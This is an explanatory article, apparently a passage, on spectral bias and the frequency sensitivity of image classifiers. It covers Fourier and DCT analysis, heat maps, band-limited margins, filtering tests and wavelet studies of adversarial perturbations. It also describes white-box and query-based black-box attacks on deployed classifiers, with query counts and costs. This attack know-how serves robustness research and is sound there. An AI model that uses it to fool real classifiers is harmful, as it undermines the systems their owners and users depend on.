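# Spectral bias and the frequency sensitivity of image classifiers

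## What are spatial frequencies, and what does an attacker on a classifier do?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "truck" or "spaniel" to an image. The image is a grid of numbers, which can also be written as a sum of wave patterns. Some of these patterns vary slowly across the picture, like a sky that darkens towards the top, and others flip between light and dark every pixel or two, like fur or gravel. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles it completes across the image. A classifier's frequency sensitivity is how much its output changes when someone changes the image slightly at a given frequency, and it differs from one frequency to another. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit slowly varying functions of their input first when they are trained by gradient descent, the usual procedure of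 adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors.

Much of the interest in the subject comes from security. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier err. Knowing which frequencies most affect the classifier's output helps attackers decide where to search for one.

### Splitting an image into waves

Take a single row of $N$ pixels with brightness values $x_0,\dots,x_{N-1}$. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) compares the row with waves that complete $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ whole cycles along it:

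$$X_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine, so $X_k$ is a complex number that records how much of each the row contains at $k$ cycles. At $k=0$ the wave is flat and the coefficient measures average brightness. In a row of eight pixels, the fastest wave has $k=4$ and takes the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on (Strang, 1999, *The Discrete Cosine Transform*). A wave with five cycles, sampled at only eight points, takes the same values as some wave with three, so the coefficients for $k=5,6,7$ add no new frequencies.

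One cycle needs at least a light pixel and a dark one, so the highest possible frequency is half the number of pixels across the image. An image 32 pixels wide can hold at most 16 cycles, and one 224 pixels wide at most 112. These are the image sizes for the two collections of labelled photographs used in most of the experiments. CIFAR-10 has 32×32 colour images in 10 classes. ImageNet, in the version that classifiers usually train on, has 1,000 classes, and the standard networks take its photographs at 224×224. With three colour channels, a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image is a list of 150,528.

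In two dimensions, each wave has a frequency along the width, $f_x$, and one along the height, $f_y$, so its stripes can run diagonally. Its overall frequency is $f=\sqrt{f_x^2+f_y^2}$. The caps of 16 and 112 apply to $f_x$ and $f_y$ separately, so the overall frequency of the finest diagonal patterns reaches about 22.6 and 158, respectively.

Most attacks that work with frequencies use a close relative, the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which needs only cosines and gives only real numbers. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, use the following version, written here for one row of $d$ pixels:

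$$V_j = N_j\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} x_i \cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{d}\left(i+\tfrac12\right)j\right],\qquad N_0=\sqrt{\tfrac1d},\quad N_j=\sqrt{\tfrac2d}\ \text{ for } j\ge 1$$

For an image, one applies the one-dimensional DCT along the rows and then along the columns, separately in each colour channel. As $i$ runs along a row, the angle inside the cosine grows by about $\pi j$, or $j/2$ full turns. DCT index $j$ therefore corresponds to $j/2$ cycles per image, so one has to halve the index before comparing a DCT result with a Fourier result.

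Guo and colleagues keep only the coefficients with the lowest indices, a square of $rd \times rd$ out of $d \times d$, and call $r$ the frequency ratio. At $r=1/8$, an ImageNet image keeps 28×28 coefficients per channel, or 2,352 in all (1/64 of the total), with frequencies up to 13.5 cycles along each side. A CIFAR-10 image keeps 4×4 coefficients per channel, with frequencies up to 1.5 cycles.

A row that brightens steadily, with the values 0, 1, 2, up to 7, shows how the DFT and DCT differ. Its squared length, the sum of the squares of its values, is 140. The DFT places 98 of this at zero frequency, 27.3 at one cycle, 8 at two, 4.7 at three and 2 at four. The DCT also places 98 at zero, but it places 41.5 at half a cycle and only 0.5 at all higher frequencies. MIT's *DCT and JPEG* (2025), a set of lecture slides, attributes the difference to how each transform handles the row's ends. The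 DFT treats the row as if it repeated forever, so the jump from 7 back to 0 counts as fine detail, while the DCT reflects the row at its ends and has no jump. JPEG compression relies on this property of the DCT. It cuts an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels, takes the DCT of each and rounds the high-frequency coefficients more coarsely. A JPEG index counts half-cycles per block, so on a 224-pixel image, which has 28 blocks along each side, index 1 corresponds to 14 cycles per image.

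Both lists in the example add up to 140. With the scaling factors given above, each transform is a rotation of the coordinates (strictly, a rotation or reflection) and leaves lengths and angles as they were. (Some texts, the MIT slides among them, divide by $N$ instead, and their coefficients do not have this property.) So if $\delta$ is a change to an image and $\delta_B$ the part of it in band $B$, a range of frequencies, then for bands that together cover the whole spectrum without overlapping

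$$\|\delta\|^2=\sum_B\|\delta_B\|^2$$

holds exactly. One can say without ambiguity that 70% of a perturbation's squared length lies below 14 cycles.

### The power spectrum of photographs

In photographs, low-frequency coefficients typically have much more power than high-frequency ones. The power spectrum of an image lists the squared size of its coefficient at each frequency. In *Image generation with shortest path diffusion*, Das, Fotiadis and colleagues (2023) averaged this spectrum over the training images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (reduced to 64×64). They fitted a curve proportional to $1/f^m$, where $f$ is the frequency, and found $m=2.1$ for CIFAR-10 and $m=2.05$ for ImageNet. With $m=2$, a coefficient at 16 cycles has on average 1/256 of the power of one at a single cycle.

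Vision scientists usually state the law for amplitude, the square root of power. In natural scenes, amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$, according to *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images*. Individual pictures follow the law only roughly. *Nature in motion* puts the typical amplitude exponent between 0.8 and 1.6, with an average near 1.2, so the power exponent, which is twice as large, typically lies between 1.6 and 3.2.

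In two dimensions, the number of coefficients at distance $f$ from zero grows in proportion to $f$, which partly offsets the fall in power per coefficient. The total power at that distance therefore falls only as $1/f$, and each doubling of frequency adds about the same amount of power. Even so, if the inverse-square law held exactly, half of the power between 1 and 112 cycles would lie below about 10.6 cycles, in fewer than 1% of the coefficients.

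By contrast, adding an independent random number to each pixel produces noise that has, on average, the same power at every frequency. Most of the noise's squared length lies at high frequencies because most coefficients are there. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, use "high" and "low" only relative to the spectrum of natural images, and on that scale pixel noise is a high-frequency disturbance. The terms also depend on image resolution, since ten cycles per image is well into the upper half of the frequencies CIFAR-10 can hold along a side but less than a tenth of the way up the range for ImageNet.

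### The input gradient and the perturbation budget

A classifier computes a score for each class and usually turns the scores into probabilities. A loss function measures the error as a single number. A common choice is $L=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$, so $L$ grows as $p_y$ falls. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

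The input gradient $g$ is the vector that gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss changes as that value changes. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta$$

The DCT preserves lengths and angles, so $g\cdot\delta$ is the same in pixel and frequency coordinates. Guo and colleagues derive that the gradient with respect to the DCT coefficients is the DCT of the pixel gradient. The squared length $\|g\|^2$, or gradient energy, can therefore be split into a sum over frequency bands, as a perturbation's squared length can.

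The perturbation $\delta$ must be limited in size, since an attacker could otherwise swap the picture for another one. Its size is usually measured with one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i|\delta_i|$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest value allowed for the chosen norm.

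The attacker's best small step depends on the budget. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker moves along $g$ and raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. If the perturbation has to stay in band $B$, the gain is about $\varepsilon\|g_B\|_2$, so the gradient energy in a band determines how much a small attack in that band can raise the loss. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm does not split exactly by frequency, because the peaks of different waves may add up at one pixel and cancel at another.

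Perturbation sizes are hard to compare across datasets without a conversion. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Guo and colleagues count an attack on ImageNet as successful once the mean squared change per value is below 0.001, which equals an $\ell_2$ norm of 12.27 over an image's 150,528 values. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same mean squared change gives an $\ell_2$ norm of only 1.75. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03 allows an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 11.6 on ImageNet, close to 12.27, but a smooth pattern that reaches 0.03 only at its peaks has a considerably smaller $\ell_2$ norm.

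### Attacks with and without the gradient

An attacker may fix the budget and look for a change within it that causes an error, or look for the smallest change that causes one. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one, which is harder to achieve.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can compute $g$. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient (or its sign) and pulls the image back inside the budget if the step took it outside. According to Guo and colleagues, this can take as few as 10 gradients against a ResNet, a common type of image network, on ImageNet. They reported that attackers without gradients needed 10,000 to 100,000 queries at the time, where a query means submitting one image to the model and reading its output.

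In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot compute the model's gradients. Some attackers train a substitute model, use its gradients to build a perturbation, and hope that the perturbation also fools the real model. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues note in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) that it often does not, especially when the attack is targeted. Others query the real model. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) gives the current definitions, in which the attacker may send up to a fixed number of queries. Each query returns either scores or probabilities (the score-based setting) or only the predicted label (the decision-based or label-only setting).

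With scores, the attacker can work out the loss at any image and so estimate the gradient from differences. The direct way is to nudge one value at a time up and down, but a single full gradient on ImageNet would then take 301,056 queries. Ilyas and colleagues nudge all values at once along random directions $u_i$, with $F$ the probability of the class they want and $\sigma$ the size of the nudge:

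$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\,u_i$$

Each direction's weight in the sum is positive if it raises the probability and negative if it lowers it. The sum is a rough estimate of the gradient and takes $2n$ queries to compute. The attacker then uses it in projected gradient descent in place of the true gradient. Other score-based attacks try random changes and keep those that move the loss in the desired direction, without estimating a gradient.

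An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns much less from each query, since most small changes to an image leave its label unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues start from an image that already has the target label and move it towards the original. To approximate a score, they add random noise to the current image many times and count how often the classifier still returns the target label. They tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random target classes and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. With full scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label, it succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

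Attacks now need far fewer queries than they did then, but the gap between score-based and label-only attacks remains. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands.

It is natural to measure an attack by the number of queries it needs, because the model's owner controls them. Ilyas and colleagues estimated what their attacks would cost at the prices of Clarifai, a company that sold access to an image classifier for at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. The median score-based attack in their tests would cost under $30 and the median label-only attack about $6,500. Slow responses and rate limits make attacks take longer. A long attack is also easy to notice because the images it sends are nearly identical. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks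 with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that a label-only attack can send up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries, and a defender who records past queries can look for them.

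## How is a classifier's sensitivity to each frequency measured?

One measure of frequency sensitivity is the gradient energy in each band. Researchers also measure the error rate under noise of a single frequency, the length of the smallest perturbation within a band that changes the label, and the accuracy after a filter removes a band from the images. These four measures can rank the same bands differently for the same classifier.

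### Adding one wave at a time

The Fourier heat map of Yin and colleagues shows a model's error rate for noise of one frequency at a time. For each frequency position $(i,j)$ they build a pattern $U_{i,j}$, a single wave scaled to length 1. They add it separately to each colour channel $X$ of a test image:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $v$ is the norm of the noise and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen at random. They classify the perturbed images and colour the point $(i,j)$ by the error rate, with the lowest frequencies at the centre of the plot. They use $v=4$ and 1,000 test images for CIFAR-10, and $v=15.7$ and the whole validation set for ImageNet.

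This noise is strong. If each channel receives the full norm $v$, as the formula is written, the wave changes a CIFAR-10 value by up to 0.18 and an ImageNet value by up to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The $\ell_2$ norm over three channels is then 6.9 on CIFAR-10, about four times the maximum allowed by Guo and colleagues' limit on the mean squared change, and 27.2 on ImageNet, about twice the maximum.

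The pattern does not depend on the image and its sign is random, so each point on the heat map gives an average-case result for one frequency. A low error rate at a point means that this wave alone rarely makes the model misclassify an image. An attacker may still succeed by combining it with neighbouring frequencies and fitting the combination to the image. Yin and colleagues also tested whole bands on CIFAR-10 by filtering random noise to a band and rescaling it to norm 8, but because the noise is random, these results are also average-case.

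Instead of the error rate, a variant of the heat map shows how far the noise moves the model's output, or the output of one of its inner layers. It can therefore show changes too small to alter the predicted label.

### Splitting the gradient by frequency

A heat map takes one pass over the test images for every frequency. The method of Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, takes one gradient per image and covers all frequencies at once:

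1. Compute the loss and its input gradient, and average the gradient over the three colour channels.
2. Take the two-dimensional DFT of the result and square the size of each coefficient, which gives a power $P(u,v)$ at each frequency position.
3. Group the positions into rings, where ring $k$ holds those whose distance $\rho(u,v)$ from zero frequency rounds to $k$ cycles. Add up the power in each ring and divide by the total, leaving out zero frequency:

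$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{\rho(u,v)=k}P(u,v)}{\sum_{\rho(u,v)\ge 1}P(u,v)}$$

4. Average these shares over 1,000 validation images.

As with the DCT, transforming the gradient gives the gradient with respect to the coefficients. Krishnamachari and colleagues prove that this holds only for transforms that preserve lengths and angles.

Like any gradient energy, the profile describes the worst case, and only for image changes small enough that the loss is approximately linear. Because the profile gives each frequency's share of the total, two models can have the same profile even if one's gradient is ten times as long as the other's. Averaging over colours also discards some of the gradient. For example, equal and opposite gradients in the red and blue channels cancel, even though raising red and lowering blue would increase the loss.

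Krishnamachari and colleagues compared their profiles with heat maps at norm 4 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. The profiles and heat maps showed the same frequencies as most important, although those frequencies differed between the datasets. The two methods also agreed for models that the researchers had trained to concentrate their gradient energy in a chosen band.

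A related method measures the frequency content of adversarial perturbations. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, attacked ImageNet classifiers using projected gradient descent with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They took the Fourier transform of the successful perturbations and computed the share of power in each octave, a band whose upper limit is twice its lower one. The profiles stayed much the same under other budgets and under an $\ell_2$ attack. Shao and colleagues call the result "reliance", but it measures the model's sensitivity to changes at each frequency, not whether the model needs the image content there.

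### The smallest perturbation within a band

Instead of fixing the size of the perturbation, one can ask how far an image lies from the nearest change of label. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, define this for a classifier $F$ and a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, such as all combinations of the waves in one band:

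$$\delta_S(x)=\arg\min_{\delta\in S}\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x)$$

The length of $\delta_S(x)$ is the image's margin in $S$, and a small margin means high sensitivity. The margin is measured with a version of DeepFool, a white-box attack, restricted to $S$. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps to the closest point where this linear version changes its label, and repeats until the real label changes. The attack may miss the shortest perturbation, so the measured margin can be somewhat too large.

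Their bands are square blocks along the diagonal of the table of DCT coefficients. On ImageNet they used blocks of 16×16 coefficients per channel. The lowest block covers 0 to 7.5 cycles along each side, and the highest covers 104 to 111.5. On CIFAR-10 they used overlapping blocks of 8×8, the lowest of which covers 0 to 3.5 cycles. Blocks on the diagonal leave out patterns that vary slowly in one direction and quickly in the other, but they found similar trends with a grid over the whole table.

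For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w\cdot x$, the margin has an exact formula:

$$\|\delta_S(x)\|_2=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w_S\|_2}$$

where $w_S$ is the part of the weight vector $w$ that lies in $S$. The weights are the gradient of the score, so a band with four times the gradient energy has half the margin. A larger band also has a smaller margin. If the energy were the same at every coefficient, a 16×16 block, which holds 1/196 of the coefficients of an ImageNet image, would have 14 times the margin of the full image space. Neural networks are not linear, and for them the margin depends on how the classifier behaves all the way out to the change of label, while the gradient describes only the starting point.

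Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 coordinates, in which a single direction carried all the information about the label. The trained network's median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it. In a three-dimensional subspace drawn without that restriction, the median was 27.9, because the subspace overlapped slightly with the informative direction. A frequency band can therefore look moderately sensitive because it overlaps slightly with a very important direction. On real images, the differences between subspaces disappeared when they replaced the DCT with a random set of axes.

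### Removing a band

The remaining measure takes something away from the image. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compute

$$X'=\mathcal F^{-1}\bigl(\mathcal F(X)\odot M\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, $\odot$ multiplies coefficient by coefficient, and the mask $M$ is 0 inside the band and 1 elsewhere. They train a network on ordinary images and subtract its accuracy on the filtered test images from its accuracy on the originals. The difference is the importance of the band.

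Removing a frequency from an image measures how much a classifier relies on the content there. In a linear classifier the score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is the image's coefficient at frequency $i$. Adding one unit of noise at that frequency changes the score by $w_i$, while deleting the frequency changes it by $w_i x_i$. A photograph's power typically falls with the square of frequency, so its coefficient at 16 cycles is about 1/16 as large as at one cycle and needs 16 times the weight to contribute as much to the score. A classifier's score can therefore change a lot when noise is added at 16 cycles but only a little when a filter removes that frequency.

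Removing a frequency band can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the task does not require the information in that band. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 to an accuracy of 94.4%. When they kept only the central 16×16 square of the test images' Fourier coefficients, which leaves frequencies up to about 8 cycles along each side, accuracy fell to 46.7%. A second ResNet18, trained on images filtered in the same way, reached 91.5% on the same filtered test images. The filtered images still contained most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, but the first network had not been trained on images without fine detail.

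Another test filters the perturbation instead of the image. Huang and colleagues computed an adversarial perturbation for each image without restricting its frequencies, kept only the low or the high frequencies of that perturbation, and added them to the image. This shows which part of an existing attack causes the errors, but it tends to understate what an attacker could do within a band, because the attack did not optimise the perturbation for that band alone.

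### One classifier, two most sensitive bands

A small example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose a linear classifier takes images with 100 frequency coefficients, and its weights are scaled so that the gradient of the score has length 1. The 10 lowest coefficients share 40% of the gradient energy equally, and the other 90 share the remaining 60% equally. Each low coefficient then has an energy of 0.04, six times the 0.0067 of each high one.

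Now add random noise of length $\varepsilon$ within a band $B$ that has $n_B$ coefficients and gradient energy $E_B$. On average each coefficient receives $\varepsilon^2/n_B$ of the squared length, so the typical change in the score is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{E_B/n_B}$$

An attacker who knows the gradient can align the whole perturbation with it and change the score by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{E_B}$$

The number of coefficients appears in the first formula but not the second. The table gives results for $\varepsilon=1$, with margins computed for an image whose score is 1 away from the point where the label changes.

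| Quantity | 10 low coefficients | 90 high coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient energy per coefficient | 0.04 | 0.0067 |
| Typical score change from random noise | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Largest score change | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Margin | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| Margin if the high band may use only 10 of its coefficients | 1.58 | 3.87 |

A heat map would be hottest at the low frequencies, where random noise does about 2.4 times as much harm as in the high band. The worst-case perturbation does more harm in the high band, because an attacker can align it with 90 small weights whose combined effect is greater than that of the 10 large ones. It can therefore be correct to report that the classifier is most sensitive to low frequencies under the first measure and to high frequencies under the second. The two measures will agree if the second uses blocks of equal size, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues do.

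The gap can be much wider on real images. At a frequency ratio of 1/8, the low band holds 1/64 of the DCT coefficients. The average-case formula counts the classifier as more sensitive to this band than to the rest of the spectrum when the band holds more than 1.6% of the gradient energy, while the worst-case formula requires more than half.

### Choices that change the result

Some published maps show only part of the spectrum. The main ImageNet heat maps of Yin and colleagues cover the central 63×63 of 224×224 positions, or 8% of them. These maps stop at 31 cycles along each side, although the image can hold 112, so their edge looks like the high end of the spectrum but is only a little over a quarter of the way up. The CIFAR-10 maps cover the full range, up to 16 cycles, which makes the two kinds of map easy to misread side by side.

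The norm $v$ matters as much. When Yin and colleagues raised it to 40 on ImageNet, the error rate was at least 95% over a large area around the centre, so differences between frequencies there were hardly visible. With very weak noise, the map would also be flat, at the model's ordinary error rate. Between these extremes, the error rate can change steeply with the norm. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that halving the magnitude of random noise in narrow bands shrank the drops in accuracy on the ImageNet validation set by roughly two orders of magnitude. Heat maps are therefore comparable only at the same norm and image size. Per pixel, $v=4$ on CIFAR-10 is about 1.8 times as strong as $v=15.7$ on ImageNet.

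Adding a wave can push pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1, and clipping them back to that range changes the noise. On a pure white area, only the dark half of each wave survives. The clipped wave has half of the original squared length, and about 40% of that is a uniform darkening, at zero frequency. A test of high-frequency noise therefore becomes partly a test of brightness. The heat-map formula of Yin and colleagues has no clipping step. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues omit clipping on purpose, because they want the distance at which the label changes and do not need a displayable image. An attacker who has to submit a real image file has to keep the pixel values in range.

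Unequal band sizes cause problems in real studies as well as in the toy example. Krishnamachari and colleagues add up the energy in each ring, and ring $k$ has about $2\pi k$ positions until the rings reach the edges of the square. When they train models to favour a band, they define low frequencies as those below $N/6$ cycles and high frequencies as those above $N/3$, for an image $N$ pixels wide. A model that was equally sensitive to every coefficient would have about 9% of its gradient energy in the low band, 26% in the middle and 65% in the high one. Octaves are also unequal, since each full octave has about four times as many positions as the one below. Researchers also measure distance from zero differently. A pattern with 10 cycles in each direction lies at 14 cycles for Krishnamachari and colleagues, at 20 for Abello and colleagues, who add the two numbers, and at 10 in *The Shape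 of Events*, which uses square rings.

Some studies report only the share of total sensitivity that falls in the low-frequency band. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) does this so that a network that responds weakly to all frequencies does not appear to prefer simple, slowly varying patterns. The share does not measure how easily perturbations change the network's predictions.

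The difficulty with filters is that removing one band may distort the image more than removing another. Abello and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving each band an equal share of the images' energy, using ten bands for larger images and five for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. However, they defined a coefficient's energy as its magnitude rather than its square, so the low bands, which have few but large coefficients, still have a larger sum of squares. On a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, removing low bands reduced accuracy the most. After they divided the loss of accuracy by the mean squared change to the image, removing middle and high bands had the largest effect. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, adjusts the strength of each filter so that removing any band changes the image by the same root-mean-square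 amount.

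## Which frequencies are standard classifiers most sensitive to?

Standard ImageNet classifiers are most sensitive to low and mid frequencies when random noise of the same norm is added to each frequency band. This is often given as the general answer, but it does not hold for CIFAR-10 classifiers, which are fragile up to the highest frequencies that their small images can hold. It also does not hold for gradient-based attacks on ImageNet models, because attackers who know the gradient find smaller perturbations when they can use the whole spectrum.

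### Noise at a single frequency

Yin and colleagues drew heat maps for two standard models. The CIFAR-10 model was a Wide ResNet-28-10, a ResNet with 28 layers that are ten times as wide as usual, and it labelled 96.3% of the unperturbed test images correctly. The ImageNet model was a ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, and it labelled 76.2% correctly. When the added waves had norm 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet, both models had high error rates at all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves of norm 15.7 reduced the ImageNet model's accuracy to below 30%. Some waves of norm 24 reduced it to below 10%, although the pictures were still recognisable.

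The standard model is robust to only a small range of low frequencies. When Yin and colleagues added noise limited to at most one cycle along each side of a CIFAR-10 image, the standard model made less than half as many errors as models trained with noise or adversarial perturbations.

The ImageNet map at norm 15.7 stops at 31 cycles, so it cannot show whether sensitivity falls off at higher frequencies. The map at norm 40 covers the full spectrum and suggests that noise at the outermost frequencies does less damage, but results with noise this strong are weak evidence about small perturbations.

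The heat maps in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) show that ImageNet classifiers are most sensitive to middle frequencies. These plots have high frequencies at the centre, the reverse of Yin and colleagues' layout. Changing single pixels almost never fooled the networks, so the weakness is specific to wave patterns. Convolutional networks were especially sensitive to certain frequencies on most datasets, but not on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

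### Random noise in a low-frequency block

Guo and colleagues measured how often low-frequency random noise changes a ResNet-50's predicted labels on 1,000 ImageNet images. They drew each noise vector at random from all vectors of a fixed length $\rho$ within the lowest $rd\times rd$ DCT coefficients, and repeated the test at several lengths. At $r=1$, the noise covers the whole spectrum.

Full-spectrum noise did the least harm at every length. Guo and colleagues compared the area under the curve of success against length, for lengths from 0 to 20, and found that success rose fastest at about $r=1/8$. Smaller and larger blocks did worse.

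Most of the noise at $r=1/8$ is above the very lowest frequencies. The block reaches 13.5 cycles along each side, and three quarters of its coefficients have at least 7 cycles in one direction or the other, so noise spread evenly over the block has three quarters of its squared length between 7 and 13.5 cycles. Since blocks half as wide and twice as wide were both less effective, the most harmful random noise on ImageNet probably lies in that range. This fits the heat map of Yin and colleagues, where noise at the very lowest frequencies does little harm and the damage starts at slightly higher frequencies.

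Because all of the blocks start at zero frequency, the test never directly compares, for example, 7 to 14 cycles with 20 to 30 cycles. It can only show that adding higher frequencies to the block dilutes the effect.

White-box attacks on ImageNet give a different ranking. Guo and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the gradient to minimise a weighted sum of a loss and the size of the perturbation, with and without the restriction to low frequencies:

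| Frequency ratio | Coefficients | Mean squared change | Approximate $\ell_2$ norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | $2.78\times10^{-5}$ | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | $6.94\times10^{-5}$ | 3.2 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | $1.61\times10^{-4}$ | 4.9 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | $1.56\times10^{-4}$ | 4.8 | 56.0% |

An attacker with the gradient needs a perturbation about 1.6 times as long when confined to low frequencies ($r=1/8$) as when using the full spectrum. Guo and colleagues call the low-frequency result near-optimal, which is fair given that the attack uses 1/64 as many coefficients. Full-spectrum perturbations are the least effective when chosen at random but the most effective when chosen with the gradient.

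### CIFAR-10 against SVHN

*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (Bernhard, Moellic et al., 2021) repeated the heat-map test on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits with the same image size. The test perturbed 1,000 correctly classified test images from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN by adding waves of norm 4. The CIFAR-10 model was sensitive to both low-frequency and high-frequency noise, while the SVHN model was sensitive to low-frequency noise but not to high or very high frequencies.

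Filtering experiments gave consistent results. As Bernhard and colleagues removed more low frequencies, accuracy fell much more slowly on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. When they removed high frequencies, it fell more slowly on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 model thus uses information from across the spectrum, while the SVHN model depends mostly on low frequencies.

The two models also had different architectures. The CIFAR-10 model was a Wide ResNet-28-8, and the SVHN model was based on VGG, an older convolutional design. The experiment alone therefore cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the network. Krishnamachari and colleagues also found different gradient profiles for these two datasets, which is some evidence that the data has an effect.

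Two findings on CIFAR-10 appear to conflict. Yin and colleagues found their model robust at the lowest frequencies, while Bernhard and colleagues describe theirs as sensitive to low frequencies. The noise had the same norm and the networks were similar. The conflict is most likely a matter of wording, since a model that withstands noise at one cycle and fails at three fits both descriptions.

### Where gradient-based perturbations lie

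A common hypothesis is that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency. Yin and colleagues tested it by running projected gradient descent on every test image and averaging the Fourier spectrum of the perturbations that caused errors. For the standard model, they describe the perturbations in the main text as more concentrated in high frequencies "relative to the statistics of natural images", but in the figure caption as uniformly distributed across frequencies.

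Both descriptions can be true, because a perturbation can have a far larger share of its content at high frequencies than a photograph does and still favour no frequency. If the spectrum of a perturbation were exactly flat on a 32×32 image, about 28% of its squared length would lie at frequencies of up to 8 cycles along each side. For an image whose power falls with the square of frequency, the figure is about 80%, leaving out average brightness. The caption describes more precisely what Yin and colleagues measured.

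Bernhard and colleagues found the same nearly uniform spectrum for a standard CIFAR-10 model, using a different gradient-based attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03. Yin and colleagues warn that such spectra depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation. The type of budget is one factor, because attacks under an $\ell_\infty$ budget tend to push neighbouring pixels by the full amount in opposite directions, which adds high-frequency content that an $\ell_2$ attack might not add.

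Bernhard and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made from only part of the spectrum transfer to a standard model. They trained other models on filtered images, attacked those models, and tested the resulting perturbations on the standard model. Fewer perturbations fooled the standard model as the filter became stricter, whether it kept low or high frequencies. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The researchers conclude that an efficient perturbation must use a wide part of the spectrum. The evidence is indirect, though, since differences in the features the models learned could also prevent transfer.

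### A wavelet analysis and its labels

In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) measured how much adversarial perturbations change each frequency band of an image. They used wavelet packets, which split a signal into a slowly varying half (a) and a quickly varying half (d), then split each half again. Three rounds give eight bands, labelled aaa to ddd. For each band, they computed the cosine similarity between the clean image and its adversarial version, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and lower if the perturbation has changed the band more.

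Averaged over three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), four networks and two gradient-based attacks, the similarity was 0.9996 in band aaa and only 0.6473 in band daa. The paper's abstract places the perturbations in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, but its conclusion places them in the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands.

The similarity scores support the conclusion's version. A band's similarity should normally lie between those of its two halves. Band da has a similarity of 0.6755, which is between those of daa (0.6473) and dad (0.6915) but below those of ada (0.8994) and dda (0.8506), the bands Zhang and colleagues treat as its halves. The letters therefore seem to run from the first split to the last, which makes daa part of the high band d.

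One more step is needed to put the bands in order. Each split keeps only every second value, and this reverses the order of frequencies inside a high band, so the half labelled "low" holds the highest frequencies. With ideal filters, the bands then line up as follows:

| Band | Frequencies, as a share of the maximum | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0 to 1/8 | 0.9996 |
| aad | 1/8 to 1/4 | 0.9713 |
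| add | 1/4 to 3/8 | 0.9385 |
| ada | 3/8 to 1/2 | 0.8994 |
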